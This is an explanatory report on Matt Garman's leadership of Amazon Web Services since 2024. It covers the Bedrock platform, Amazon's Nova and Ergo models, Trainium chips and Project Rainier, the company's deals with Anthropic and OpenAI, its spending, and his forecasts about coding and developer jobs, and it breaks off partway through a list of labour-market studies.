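# Matt Garman as chief executive of Amazon Web Services: AI strategy and public statements since 2024

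## What does Matt Garman run, and what is his AI strategy?

Matt Garman is the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. AWS owns data centres and rents out the servers in them over the internet, so a bank or a video service does not have to buy and run its own machines. Customers rent processing power, storage and databases, and can also pay to use artificial intelligence.

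AWS sells AI models, both its own and other companies', and the computing needed for training, inference and agents. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers by running the model over huge amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, and providers usually charge for it by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. An agent is a program in which a model plans and carries out a multi-step task, using other software as tools.

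Garman has spent almost his whole career at AWS. He took two degrees in industrial engineering at Stanford and worked at startups before going to business school. According to Amazon's profile of him, he chose his internship in the summer of 2005 after Andy Jassy, who was building AWS in secret, told the interns that he could not say much about the new business. Garman returned full-time in 2006 as a product manager, when AWS had three salespeople worldwide. Its early products included EC2, which rents out virtual servers, and the first service Garman led was Elastic Block Store, which provides storage. From 2020 he ran sales and marketing. *Matt Garman rose from intern to AWS CEO* (Del Rey, 2024) reports that many insiders expected him to get the top job in 2021, when Jassy left it to run all of Amazon. Amazon chose Adam Selipsky instead, and Garman succeeded him in June 2024.

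AWS brings in less than a quarter of Amazon's sales and most of its profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported, AWS had sales of $46.0 billion, up 39.3% on the year, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Its operating income was $17.8 billion, out of $28.1 billion for the whole company. It is still the largest cloud provider, but its two main rivals are growing faster. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, put the companies' results beside market shares from Synergy Research Group, a firm that tracks the industry:

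| Provider | Revenue, Q3 2026 | Growth in a year | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | 20% | 19% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | 13% | 16% |

### The strategy as he states it

Garman gave his fullest account of the strategy to TIME in December 2024, six months into the job. He said AWS expected AI to change every industry and set out to build a platform on which customers could make their own AI applications, because most of them are organisations with valuable data and systems to protect. "We didn't rush really quickly to throw a chatbot up on our website," he said. The platform had to offer many models, connect to the data a company already held, and keep that data secure.

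The centre of the platform is Bedrock, which AWS launched in April 2023. A customer's software sends Bedrock a request specifying a model, and AWS runs that model on its own servers and returns the answer. The catalogue includes models from direct competitors. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon added OpenAI's GPT-6 models, new Claude models from Anthropic, Grok 4.7 from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and two Chinese models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3.

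Garman told TIME that there would be perhaps half a dozen to a dozen very large models, probably fewer than ten, each good at different things. Jassy made much the same prediction in October 2026. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call, reports that he expected six to eight comparable leading models within two to three years, with most companies using several, sometimes inside one application. AWS's strategy depends heavily on this forecast. If one developer pulled far ahead, customers would want that developer's model and could buy it directly, so AWS's wide selection would be worth much less.

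Garman used an insurer as an example of a customer. Such a company might want an assistant that answers policyholders' questions, and its policy documents and claims records would already be in AWS storage. Its developers would choose a model in Bedrock and connect it to the documents. When a customer asked whether the policy covers a burst pipe, the software would find the relevant clauses and give them to the model with the question, so that the answer is based on the policy rather than on what the model learned in training. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. The developers would also set guardrails, which are rules about what the assistant may say. Garman pointed out that an insurance application should not give healthcare advice, whereas a healthcare application may need to. If a cheaper model became available, the insurer could try it on the same questions and switch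 without moving its data or rules.

The AI strategy also helps AWS sell its other services. The insurer in the example pays for storage, search and servers as well as the model's answers. Garman told TIME that companies whose data is stuck on their own premises cannot take advantage of AI, and he made moving them to the cloud a priority for 2025.

### Three keynotes

Each December, Garman presents the year's products at re:Invent, the AWS conference in Las Vegas. In his first keynote as chief executive, in 2024, he presented inference as something every application would need and prominently featured AWS's Trainium chips as a cheaper way to run it. In 2025 he focused on agents, introducing tools for building them and new ways for companies to customize models with their own data.

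By 2026, the discussion had turned to whether companies could trust AI agents enough to use them. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes Garman as saying that AWS was building "the technological foundation for the agentic era". He also described agents themselves as a new kind of customer. *Trust and security top of mind* (Kelly, 2026) quotes him as saying that agents differ from earlier software because people instruct them "with intentions and goals". AWS's launches included Greenlight, a service that checks agents' actions against rules.

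### Amazon's own models

Selling other companies' models leaves AWS dependent on those companies, and Amazon also presented work by its own model-builders at each of the three conferences. In 2024 this was Nova, a family of models that Jassy presented rather than Garman. TIME asked Garman whether Nova was meant to compete directly with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. He said yes, but added that Amazon had aimed for fast responses and a good price for the performance, and that some other models were better at other things. Del Rey quotes the first impression of Simon Willison, an independent software developer who writes about AI models, that Amazon "may have earned a spot among the top tier of model providers".

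Nova Forge, from December 2025, gives customers access to versions of Nova saved partway through training. Customers mix their own data with Amazon's and continue the training, so that the model learns their material alongside everything else. They then run the resulting private variant of Nova on Bedrock. This addresses a limit of finished models. A company can train a finished model a little further on its own examples, but this works better for tone and format than for deep knowledge of a specialised field, and too much of it can damage the model's existing knowledge.

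On December 1, 2026, Amazon announced Ergo, its first open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Peter DeSantis, who leads the company's work on artificial general intelligence, presented it. The strongest alternatives are Chinese, and according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026), AWS said customers had been asking for an open-weight model from a US provider.

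The model has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for any one token, which makes a model this large much cheaper to run. 金 (2026), in *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了*, a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives these details and lists the price on Bedrock as $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*, noted that the model runs on Bedrock at over 400 tokens a second.

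Most of the test results come from Amazon (2026) itself, in its launch announcement, but the announcement marks which scores come from independently run public leaderboards. A selection, with the strongest rival open-weight model and three leading closed ones:

| Test | Who ran it | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | Independent | 70.0 | 73.3 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
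| Briefcase-AA (professional work, Elo rating) | Independent | 1615 | 1672 | 1570 | 1797 | 1783 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | Amazon | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.2 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's in-house coding tasks) | Amazon | 65.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon | 21.3 | 35.7 | 67.9 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

On the two independent tests, Ergo beats GPT-6 Astra and loses to Kimi, which is a strong result for a first open model. Amazon's headline charts are a little flattering, however, because they rank Ergo second on both DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA but leave out Fable 5.2, which scored higher on each. Ergo is far behind the closed models on scientific tasks and on Amazon's own coding tasks, which Amazon kept out of the training data and considers the most objective measure. Ergo's appeal is good work at a low price. On the in-house coding tasks, it averaged 14.3 minutes and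 $1.41, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi.

### Was AWS late?

When Garman took over, many people thought Amazon had missed the start of generative AI. Cate Ciccolone, a former AWS security consultant, told Del Rey in 2024 that for a lot of people in the industry thinking of AI, "AWS is not gonna be the 1st, 2nd, or 3rd choice".

Garman has never really denied that AWS lagged, but he says the lag was deliberate. He told Brady (2025), in *Amazon Web Services CEO Matt Garman talks about why the company lagged*, that AWS had lacked "some of the whiz-bangy things" that a company could release in a hurry. Instead, it had asked how to give customers a base for building AI applications without risking security or reliability. He said corporate customers were now building "real applications", as opposed to "just a chat bot that's up on their website".

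Bedrock appeared within six months of ChatGPT, so AWS did put the platform first. But it also built a chatbot, Q, whose early versions were poor. One AWS manager told Del Rey that its answers on coding could be "comically incorrect at times", and another told him that it referred to code libraries that did not exist. Q improved after AWS moved it to newer versions of Anthropic's Claude, and AWS's spokesperson replied that it ranked highly on leaderboards for coding assistants. Still, the managers' accounts suggest that AWS was careful but also short of good products, which a preference for secure foundations does not explain.

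AWS has done well since then, which weakens the argument. Whatever it missed in 2023 did not do lasting harm to the business. Its revenue grew by 20% in 2025 and was growing at nearly twice that rate by the third quarter of 2026. Bedrock handled almost 17 times as many tokens as a year before, and Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on it.

But the market grew even faster, by 55% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. When Garman started, AWS had 32% of it and Google 12%, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud is a Global Market* (2024). Google has since cut AWS's lead from 20 percentage points to 10. Over the past year, Google's quarterly cloud revenue rose by about $15.5 billion, compared with $13 billion for AWS, from a base less than half the size. Google had a chatbot on its website the whole time, and that does not seem to have driven away business customers.

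Neither set of figures is a clean test. Jassy told investors in October that customers were taking up new capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Growth therefore depends partly on how quickly each company can build, and Amazon plans to spend $220 billion this year. AWS's revenue also includes what AI developers pay for computing, which is weak evidence of whether an insurer values guardrails. After the latest re:Invent, Hof (2026) wrote in *AWS reinvents the cloud for its newest customers* that people had seen Amazon as falling behind, "sometimes correctly", and that it was now trying to put that right, which seems a fair assessment.

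### OpenAI joins Anthropic

For Garman's first two years, Bedrock promised customers choice but could not offer OpenAI's GPT models, because Microsoft had exclusive rights to sell them through its cloud. Amazon gained access to them through computing and investment deals with OpenAI. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to rent $38 billion of AWS capacity over seven years, and in early 2026 Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI.

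In the last week of April 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement, and AWS immediately announced that it would offer the latest GPT models and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *AWS CEO Matt Garman sees huge business opportunity for Amazon* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Garman would not give the financial terms but said they include a share of revenue. In the third quarter, AWS opened a public preview of Bedrock Managed Agents, an OpenAI-powered service for building and running agents. At re:Invent in December, AWS and OpenAI announced a joint engineering offering, and AWS added GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's model for finding and fixing security flaws, to Bedrock.

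Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, when Garman told TIME that Anthropic had "the leading model in the world right now". Amazon now owns part of two fierce competitors, rents computing to both and sells both companies' models. For customers, this is the strategy working as described, but it is also a hedge for Amazon, which earns something whichever of the two they pick.

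The effect on Anthropic is harder to judge. It used to be AWS's main answer to Microsoft and OpenAI but has lost that position, and AWS has built at least one prominent service around OpenAI. But Anthropic is also becoming less of a junior partner. In the third quarter of 2026 it entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure providers for the first time, with 2% of the market. Amazon is Anthropic's investor, supplier and reseller, and now to some extent its competitor in cloud services and, with Ergo, in models.

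### Remaking business software

AWS mostly sells components for building software, but it has also begun to sell finished applications. On April 28, 2026, the day it announced the OpenAI models, it launched three applications for hiring, healthcare and supply chains, along with Quick, a desktop assistant for jobs like preparing presentations and arranging meetings. People can use Quick without being AWS customers.

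The timing was bold because investors were worried about a "SaaSpocalypse", in which AI would wreck the market for software as a service (programs that companies rent by subscription, such as Salesforce's). They feared that companies would stop paying for these programs if agents could do the work or write replacements. Garman partly agreed, telling Oreskovic that so much work was moving to AI and agents that "everything is going to be remade", but he expected companies to keep buying software. He predicted that there would be millions of successful applications and that Amazon would build only a handful of them. He thought many of these could earn higher margins than renting out infrastructure.

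On this view, AI threatens particular software companies more than it threatens the software market, because somebody has to build, run and maintain the new applications, and most businesses would rather pay for that than do it themselves. Garman has an obvious interest in this being true, since many software companies run on AWS, and both established and new ones would need it. The evidence so far is mixed. Hof noted that in the first week of December 2026, shares in Salesforce, Okta and MongoDB fell after their latest results, while Snowflake impressed investors. That is consistent with AI helping some software companies and hurting others, but share prices follow expectations of growth, and it will take longer to see whether businesses are cancelling their subscriptions.

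## Why does AWS build its own AI chips, and what is Project Rainier?

Most AI developers train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia. AWS buys large numbers of these GPUs to rent out, and Nvidia charges far more for them than they cost to make. AWS's alternative is Trainium, a chip built specifically for AI. Amazon's chip design group, Annapurna Labs, designs it and pays outside factories to manufacture it. Amazon therefore avoids Nvidia's markup, and can keep the savings or charge customers less. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) uses the remark "your margin is my opportunity," by Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, to sum up what the company stands to gain.

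Trainium also gives AWS a second source of chips when Nvidia cannot deliver enough, although Amazon and Nvidia compete for the same manufacturers' capacity. It gives AWS's engineers control of the whole system, too. Rami Sinno, an engineering director at Annapurna, said in Data Center Frontier's *Amazon’s Project Rainier Sets New Standard for AI Supercomputing at Scale* (2025) that the best fix for a problem might be changing how power reaches the machines or rewriting the software that coordinates them. A company that buys finished chips has fewer of these options.

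The main drawback is software. Programmers have spent years writing and tuning AI software for Nvidia's chips, which have hundreds of small calculating units. Trainium has a few large ones, so a program tuned for Nvidia may run slowly on it or not run at all. The first Trainium chip, from 2022, also had slow connections and many software bugs. *Amazon's AI Self Sufficiency* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) reports that it was uncompetitive for training large models and that Amazon used it to train simpler ones, such as models that detect credit card fraud.

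Adapting software for a different chip takes expert engineers' time, so a cheaper chip appeals most to companies with enormous computing bills. Other companies can avoid this work by using Bedrock, because AWS adapts each model once and customers only send it requests. Amazon said that by April 2026 Bedrock was running most of its inference on Trainium.

### How Project Rainier works

AWS built Project Rainier so that Anthropic could train and run Claude on Trainium2, the second generation of AWS's Trainium chip. Training a large model takes far more calculation than one chip can do in a reasonable time, so engineers divide the work among many thousands. The chips have to keep exchanging results, and they sit idle when data arrives late.

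AWS joins four servers, each containing 16 Trainium2 chips, to make a 64-chip UltraServer that fills two racks. Inside the UltraServer, cables called NeuronLink connect each chip directly to its neighbours, so data does not have to pass through separate network switches. A second network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), connects UltraServers within and between buildings.

EFA reaches much further than NeuronLink, but Patel and colleagues calculated that a chip in an UltraServer can send data 25.6 times as fast over NeuronLink as over EFA. Engineers therefore have to place work according to how often chips need to exchange data. Chips in the same UltraServer can share a single large calculation, constantly exchanging partial results. Separate groups of UltraServers can each train a copy of the model on different data and combine their adjustments to its weights less often, over EFA.

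Amazon describes the cluster as "tens of thousands of these UltraServers", which does not fit its chip count. Each UltraServer holds 64 chips, so 500,000 chips would fill about 7,800 of them, and even a million would fill only about 15,600. The phrase would fit the smaller 16-chip servers, since 500,000 chips would fill about 31,000 of those.

AWS announced Project Rainier in December 2024, with plans to use hundreds of thousands of chips. By late October 2025, it was running with nearly 500,000. Amazon said this gave Anthropic more than five times the computing power it had used to train its previous models. Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025) reported that Rainier would grow to a million chips. In April 2026, when the two companies announced an agreement, Anthropic said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon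 still put Rainier at nearly half a million. Anthropic's figure probably includes AWS chips outside Rainier.

The cluster is also less powerful than its chip count suggests. Patel and colleagues estimated that 400,000 Trainium2 chips, the number they expected at the time, would have less raw computing power than 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. They thought Anthropic would struggle to coordinate so many weaker chips in training and that most Trainium2 chips would be used for inference. Anthropic has since committed to two more generations of Trainium, so the difficulties were evidently manageable.

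### Power and water in Indiana

Rainier's main campus is in St. Joseph County, Indiana. Patel and colleagues estimated that each UltraServer draws 48 kilowatts, so 7,800 of them would need about 375 megawatts. In 2024 the campus had seven buildings, with 455 megawatts for computing equipment. AWS planned nine more, which would bring the total to 1,040 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The New York Times later reported that the campus could grow to 30 buildings.

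People who live near large data centres often object to their demands on the water supply and the electricity grid. Amazon says the Indiana site will use only outside air for cooling from October to March, and will need water for just a few hours on an average day in the other months. It puts AWS's average water use at 0.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, compared with 0.375 for the industry.

That rate is good, but neighbours who share the water will care more about the total. At AWS's average rate, the first seven buildings would use about 600 million litres a year if they ran at full power, enough to fill about 240 Olympic swimming pools. Amazon says it matched all its electricity use with renewable energy in 2023 and 2024, but this does little for the local grid if the wind or solar farm is in another state.

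### Amazon and Anthropic

By the time it announced Rainier, Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic, and it paid this in stages up to late 2025. In April 2026 it invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, tied to commercial milestones. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon had paid $5 billion of that $20 billion by the end of June, which brought its total investment to $18 billion and left $15 billion available.

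More of the terms became public in October, when Anthropic applied to list its shares on the stock market. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. Anthropic blacked out the amounts of computing capacity that unlock the rest of Amazon's money. The shares Amazon bought in 2026 carry no votes, so its influence over Anthropic comes mainly from being a supplier.

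In return for the computing, Anthropic agreed in April to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. The deal secures up to five gigawatts of capacity, with nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 due by the end of 2026, and it extends to Trainium4 and possibly later chips. A filing in November gave the exact minimum, alongside similar deals with two other cloud companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, set them out and worked out the yearly averages:

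| Supplier | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic still calls AWS its primary training and cloud provider, but it has promised Google more money over a shorter period. It runs Claude on Trainium, Google's own AI chips (TPUs) and Nvidia's GPUs. In July 2026 it agreed to buy up to two gigawatts of capacity from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Its commitments to all suppliers total $895.4 billion, and its minimum commitment to Amazon is about 12% of that. Anthropic has to maintain software for several kinds of chip, but it is much less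 exposed if one of them falls behind.

Anthropic also helps design Trainium. Amazon says Anthropic's engineers and Annapurna's are in touch almost daily about everything from small optimisations to the architecture of future chips. Chips take years to develop, so AWS benefits from learning early what the largest models will need.

### How good are the newer chips?

Trainium3 went on general sale in December 2025, and strong outside evidence of its quality came a year later. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed recorded sessions of real coding agents on a Trainium3 server and compared its output per dollar with that of rival chips, counting the cost of both buying and running the hardware. Trainium3 beat every rival except Nvidia's newest chip, Vera Rubin, at every response speed they measured, though it still had room to start its answers faster. They also judged that software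 was no longer the "humongous challenge" it had once been for Trainium.

Annapurna's engineers helped validate the experiments, so the results warrant some caution, but the benchmark and its data are open for others to check. The test covers only inference, so it does not show how well Trainium3 trains models. It also measures what the chip costs its owner, not what AWS charges. In October, Jassy said customers had saved over $2 billion in the third quarter by using Amazon's chips, 鲍 reported, but this is Amazon's own figure and includes Graviton, its general-purpose processor.

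| Chip | Status | Main result or specification | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium1 | Released in 2022 | Uncompetitive for training large models | Outside analysts |
| Trainium2 | Released in December 2024 | 96 gigabytes of memory, 64 chips to an UltraServer | AWS |
| Trainium3 | Released in December 2025 | More output per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 | Outside analysts, with AWS's help |
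| Trainium3SR | Limited preview from December 2026 | Up to 2,200 tokens a second with Ergo | AWS |
| Trainium4 | Expected from the second half of 2027 | Twice Trainium3's memory and five times its memory bandwidth | AWS's projection |

Trainium3SR pairs a Trainium3 chip with a new chip containing a large amount of very fast memory. The memory is meant to reduce a delay in generating answers, which Dotson (2026) explains in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill that takes a lot of calculation. It then produces the answer one token at a time, a stage called decoding. Each token takes little calculation, but the hardware has to fetch the model's weights from memory every time, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for them.

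Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token. If each parameter takes up one byte, the hardware must read 55 gigabytes to produce a token, or 22 terabytes a second to produce 400 tokens a second. A Trainium2 chip can read only 2.9 terabytes a second. Engineers can spread the model over many chips and have it guess several tokens at a time, but memory remains the bottleneck. In Trainium3SR, Trainium3 does the prefill and the new chip does the decoding, using SRAM, which is memory built into the chip. AWS reports that this raises Ergo's peak speed from just over 400 tokens a second to 2,200. SRAM takes up a lot of space on a chip, so a large model needs many chips. The extra speed is most useful for agents that work through dozens of steps in sequence.

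In December 2025, AWS aimed for Trainium4 to deliver at least six times Trainium3's performance in FP4, a format for storing numbers. In a keynote a year later, Garman raised this to ten times, with five times the memory bandwidth (the speed of reading from memory), twice the memory and twice the power efficiency (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

FP4 stores each number in four bits, which allows only 16 combinations. In the usual version, the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so 2.6 rounds to 3. Software limits the rounding error by giving each small group of numbers its own scaling factor, and many models lose little accuracy. Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters need 2.2 terabytes of memory at 16 bits each, but only about 0.55 terabytes in FP4.

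The tenfold figure applies only to calculations in this format. Ordinary text generation depends more on memory bandwidth, so it may speed up by closer to five times. AWS does not expect Trainium4 UltraServers in production until the second half of 2027, so outsiders cannot check these figures on working systems before then.

### Are Trainium and Nvidia rivals?

Garman presents Trainium as an option alongside Nvidia's chips, not a replacement for them. When analysts asked him in December 2025 how AWS's chips compared with others, he said AWS was buying plenty of chips from Nvidia and AMD and would follow demand, according to Constellation Research's *AWS CEO Garman on hardware ambitions, Trainium demand, AI and jobs*. He added that Trainium4 would work with NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for linking chips. In the December 2026 keynote, he said AWS had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia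 GPUs and planned to add 2 million more over two years. AWS began renting out Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips the same day.

Judging by Amazon's installation figures, he seems to mean it. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. That comes to about 2.25 million a year. If that pace held, 2 million Nvidia GPUs would be a little under half of the AI chips Amazon installed over the two years, and most of the rest would presumably be Trainium. AWS can sell capacity on both as long as customers want more computing than it can supply.

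Garman told the analysts that AWS did not sell hardware and did not necessarily plan to, although he would not rule it out. Jassy now intends to sell Trainium chips for use outside AWS from late 2027, which would put Amazon in direct competition with Nvidia. The decision may not have been Garman's. Xie and colleagues point out that Annapurna, the chip group on which AWS depends, has been in a separate organisation under Peter DeSantis since December 2025, reporting to Jassy rather than to Garman.

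### Is the spending safe?

Amazon spent $128 billion on equipment and property in 2025 and planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026, mostly for AI. In July it raised the 2026 plan to $220 billion, and it expects to spend significantly more in 2027. Over the year to September 2026, its spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $42.4 billion, whereas a year earlier it had $14.8 billion left over. D'Innocenzio reports that worry about this helped push the shares down 7% after the October results.

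Garman defended the spending as "not speculative" in Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, a June 2026 interview. AWS has to secure land and power three to five years ahead, when it knows little about demand, but he said it could sell any it didn't need. It orders servers and chips only when it has a good idea of demand three to six months out. Many customers also sign up for three to five years, which reduces the risk further.

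The argument about land is true, but the larger risk is in the chips, which make up much of the cost of an AI data centre and lose value quickly. Amazon writes off AI hardware over five years because, Garman told analysts, it may not last as long as other equipment. If AWS needed to sell land and power because demand for AI had fallen, its competitors would probably be selling too.

Ordering late protects AWS better, because it can stop buying when demand weakens. Late ordering does not help with chips already installed, which have to earn money for years. For those, AWS depends on customers' commitments. At the end of September, its backlog of signed but undelivered business was $578 billion.

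Much of the backlog appears to come from two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $248 billion of contracts between them and Amazon. If the backlog includes all of these contracts, they make up about 43% of it. The true share could be lower, because the article counts some contracts at their maximum value.

Amazon has also invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so some of its money comes back to it as payment for computing, as The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* noted. This explains only a small part of the Anthropic deal, because Amazon's $18 billion is about a sixth of the $110 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend. Anthropic also has other means of paying. It had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments,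 nearly twice the $69.8 billion it owes all its computing suppliers over the following year. It must pay Amazon's minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract. OpenAI's commitments are harder to assess, because most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms.

More broadly, Garman responds to talk of a bubble by saying that ordinary companies are now making money from AI. He told Platformer that he had asked about a hundred chief information officers whether they were seeing materially positive returns or expected high ones within a couple of months, and 90% raised their hands. This is weak evidence because the question combined actual returns with expected ones, and Garman was asking as a supplier. He also acknowledged that companies were shutting down at least as many experiments as they were expanding.

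Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. From its current annual revenue rate of $184 billion, that means adding over $70 billion in the first year, while Anthropic's minimum spending averages $11 billion a year. AWS therefore needs the AI developers to spend far more than their minimums, or many other customers to spend more. If one of the developers cut back, AWS could offer its Nvidia GPUs to almost anyone, but Trainium chips would be harder to rent out directly because fewer companies have adapted their software to them. AWS would probably have to use those chips to serve Bedrock customers.

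## Was he right that developers would stop coding, and what does he say about jobs?

In an internal talk in June 2024, the month he became chief executive, Garman said that most developers might soon stop writing code. Business Insider obtained a recording and reported his remarks that August. Slashdot's *AWS CEO Says Most Developers Could Stop Coding Soon* quotes him as saying that "24 months from now, or some amount of time", "it's possible that most developers are not coding", though he couldn't predict exactly when.

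Garman meant this as career advice. He said coding is "just kind of like the language that we talk to ..." and that the real skill is deciding what to build. Developers would need to understand their customers better, because they would spend more of their time on that and less on writing code. He also encouraged staff to look for ways to use AI in their work, according to DailyAI (2024).

Many headlines were less precise. Windows Central's *Amazon cloud boss echoes NVIDIA CEO's of coding being dead* quotes his sentence in its headline but cuts "or some amount of time" without marking the omission. heise's *AWS boss* said in its headline that many programmers would soon have to change jobs, although the article describes his tone as optimistic. DailyAI's headline said AI would replace Amazon's developers within 24 months. In the published remarks, Garman predicted that developers' work would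 change but did not say that Amazon would need fewer of them.

### Did developers stop coding?

The two hedges made the forecast almost impossible to get wrong, so the 24-month deadline is a more useful test. Garman accepted that deadline in June 2026, when Casey Newton, who runs Platformer, asked how close Amazon had come. He said "Close," but "we probably didn't exactly hit it". He said most of Amazon's engineers no longer write code line by line, although people still write most of certain kinds of code. Engineers increasingly direct agents and spend their time deciding what to build and how the parts should fit together.

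If that is accurate, the forecast came true at Amazon in the ordinary sense. Garman seems to have judged himself by a stricter standard, in which agents do all the coding, testing and patching.

He gave no figures, however, and AWS sells a coding tool, Kiro. Amazon has also had trouble measuring its staff's use of AI. It set up internal leaderboards to encourage that use, and the Financial Times reported that some employees ran unnecessary tasks on an agent platform called Meshclaw to raise their scores. Amazon dropped the leaderboards. Garman told Newton that the company had chosen the wrong measure and that people had found "a way around the measurement", though he thought the problem was worse at other companies.

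In an October 2026 memo to Amazon's developers, the company's senior engineers went further and called measures such as token usage and the number of code changes "deeply flawed", because a team can raise them without producing anything useful (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). But they wrote that these measures correlated well with results, and told developers to learn to use AI as soon as possible. High AI usage at Amazon is therefore some evidence that the work has changed, but not proof.

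Examples from other companies support Garman's account. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. The engineer moved about 535,000 lines in 11 days, far more than anyone could type. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines, and one engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work.

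These two projects show that developers can now produce large programs without typing the code themselves. Both were rewrites, though, so the agents had a working program to copy and test against. The projects also don't establish how many developers work this way.

Garman thinks that building a major system from nothing is much harder. He told Newton that nobody can tell an AI to "go write S3" and get S3, AWS's main storage service, and that this was "a really long way away". AWS designs S3 so that a customer who stores ten million files can expect to lose one about every 10,000 years. Achieving that means planning for failing disks, lost power and faulty updates, and then running the system for years, so the code is only part of the work. Garman is probably right that no AI could do all of this unaided today. But coding agents have improved so quickly since 2024 that this forecast looks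 riskier than his first one.

### Do companies need fewer developers?

A developer who stops writing code may still have plenty to do. In December 2024, AWS said that developers reported spending only about an hour a day on coding (Lake, 2024, *Amazon says developers spend ‘just one hour per day’ on actual coding*). If AI took over that entire hour of an eight-hour day, seven developers could do the work of eight. That would be a useful saving, but it would not come close to eliminating the profession.

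The real saving could be larger, because agents now also test code, find faults and install security fixes, or smaller, because work piles up elsewhere. Garman told Newton that some Amazon teams spend more time "babysitting deployments", or watching over the release of new code, because the release systems have not caught up with the faster coding. Cheaper software also makes more projects worth doing. The Stack reports that Garman expected the world to need more developers.

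Amazon employed more developers in June 2026 than two years earlier, according to *‘Wipe out and change are different’* (Fore, 2026). Garman had said in the spring that Amazon was hiring "just as many software developers as we ever had" (CRN, *AWS CEO Says AI Not ‘Taking Away Jobs’*). The head of an AWS partner company told CRN that the company was also still hiring developers, who now spent more time on work for customers.

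By June, Garman was making a much bigger claim, telling Newton that more software developers were "being hired this year than ever before in history". He cited no data, and official US statistics can't be used to check the claim, because the government's monthly survey of hiring sorts new hires by industry rather than occupation, and its occupational figures count people in jobs rather than people starting them. To set a record, hiring would also have to exceed the levels reached in the boom of 2021 and 2022. The claim may be true of Amazon, but there is no good reason to accept it for the whole economy.

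Research on the wider labour market gives a mixed picture, and the clearest signs of harm are among young people. A Stanford study from August 2025 had already found a disproportionate effect on workers aged 22 to 25, particularly software engineers and customer service agents, as Rogelberg (2025) noted in *AWS CEO says replacing young employees with AI*. Three studies followed in 2026:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
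- In France, the Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It saw no discernible fall in the total number of employees.
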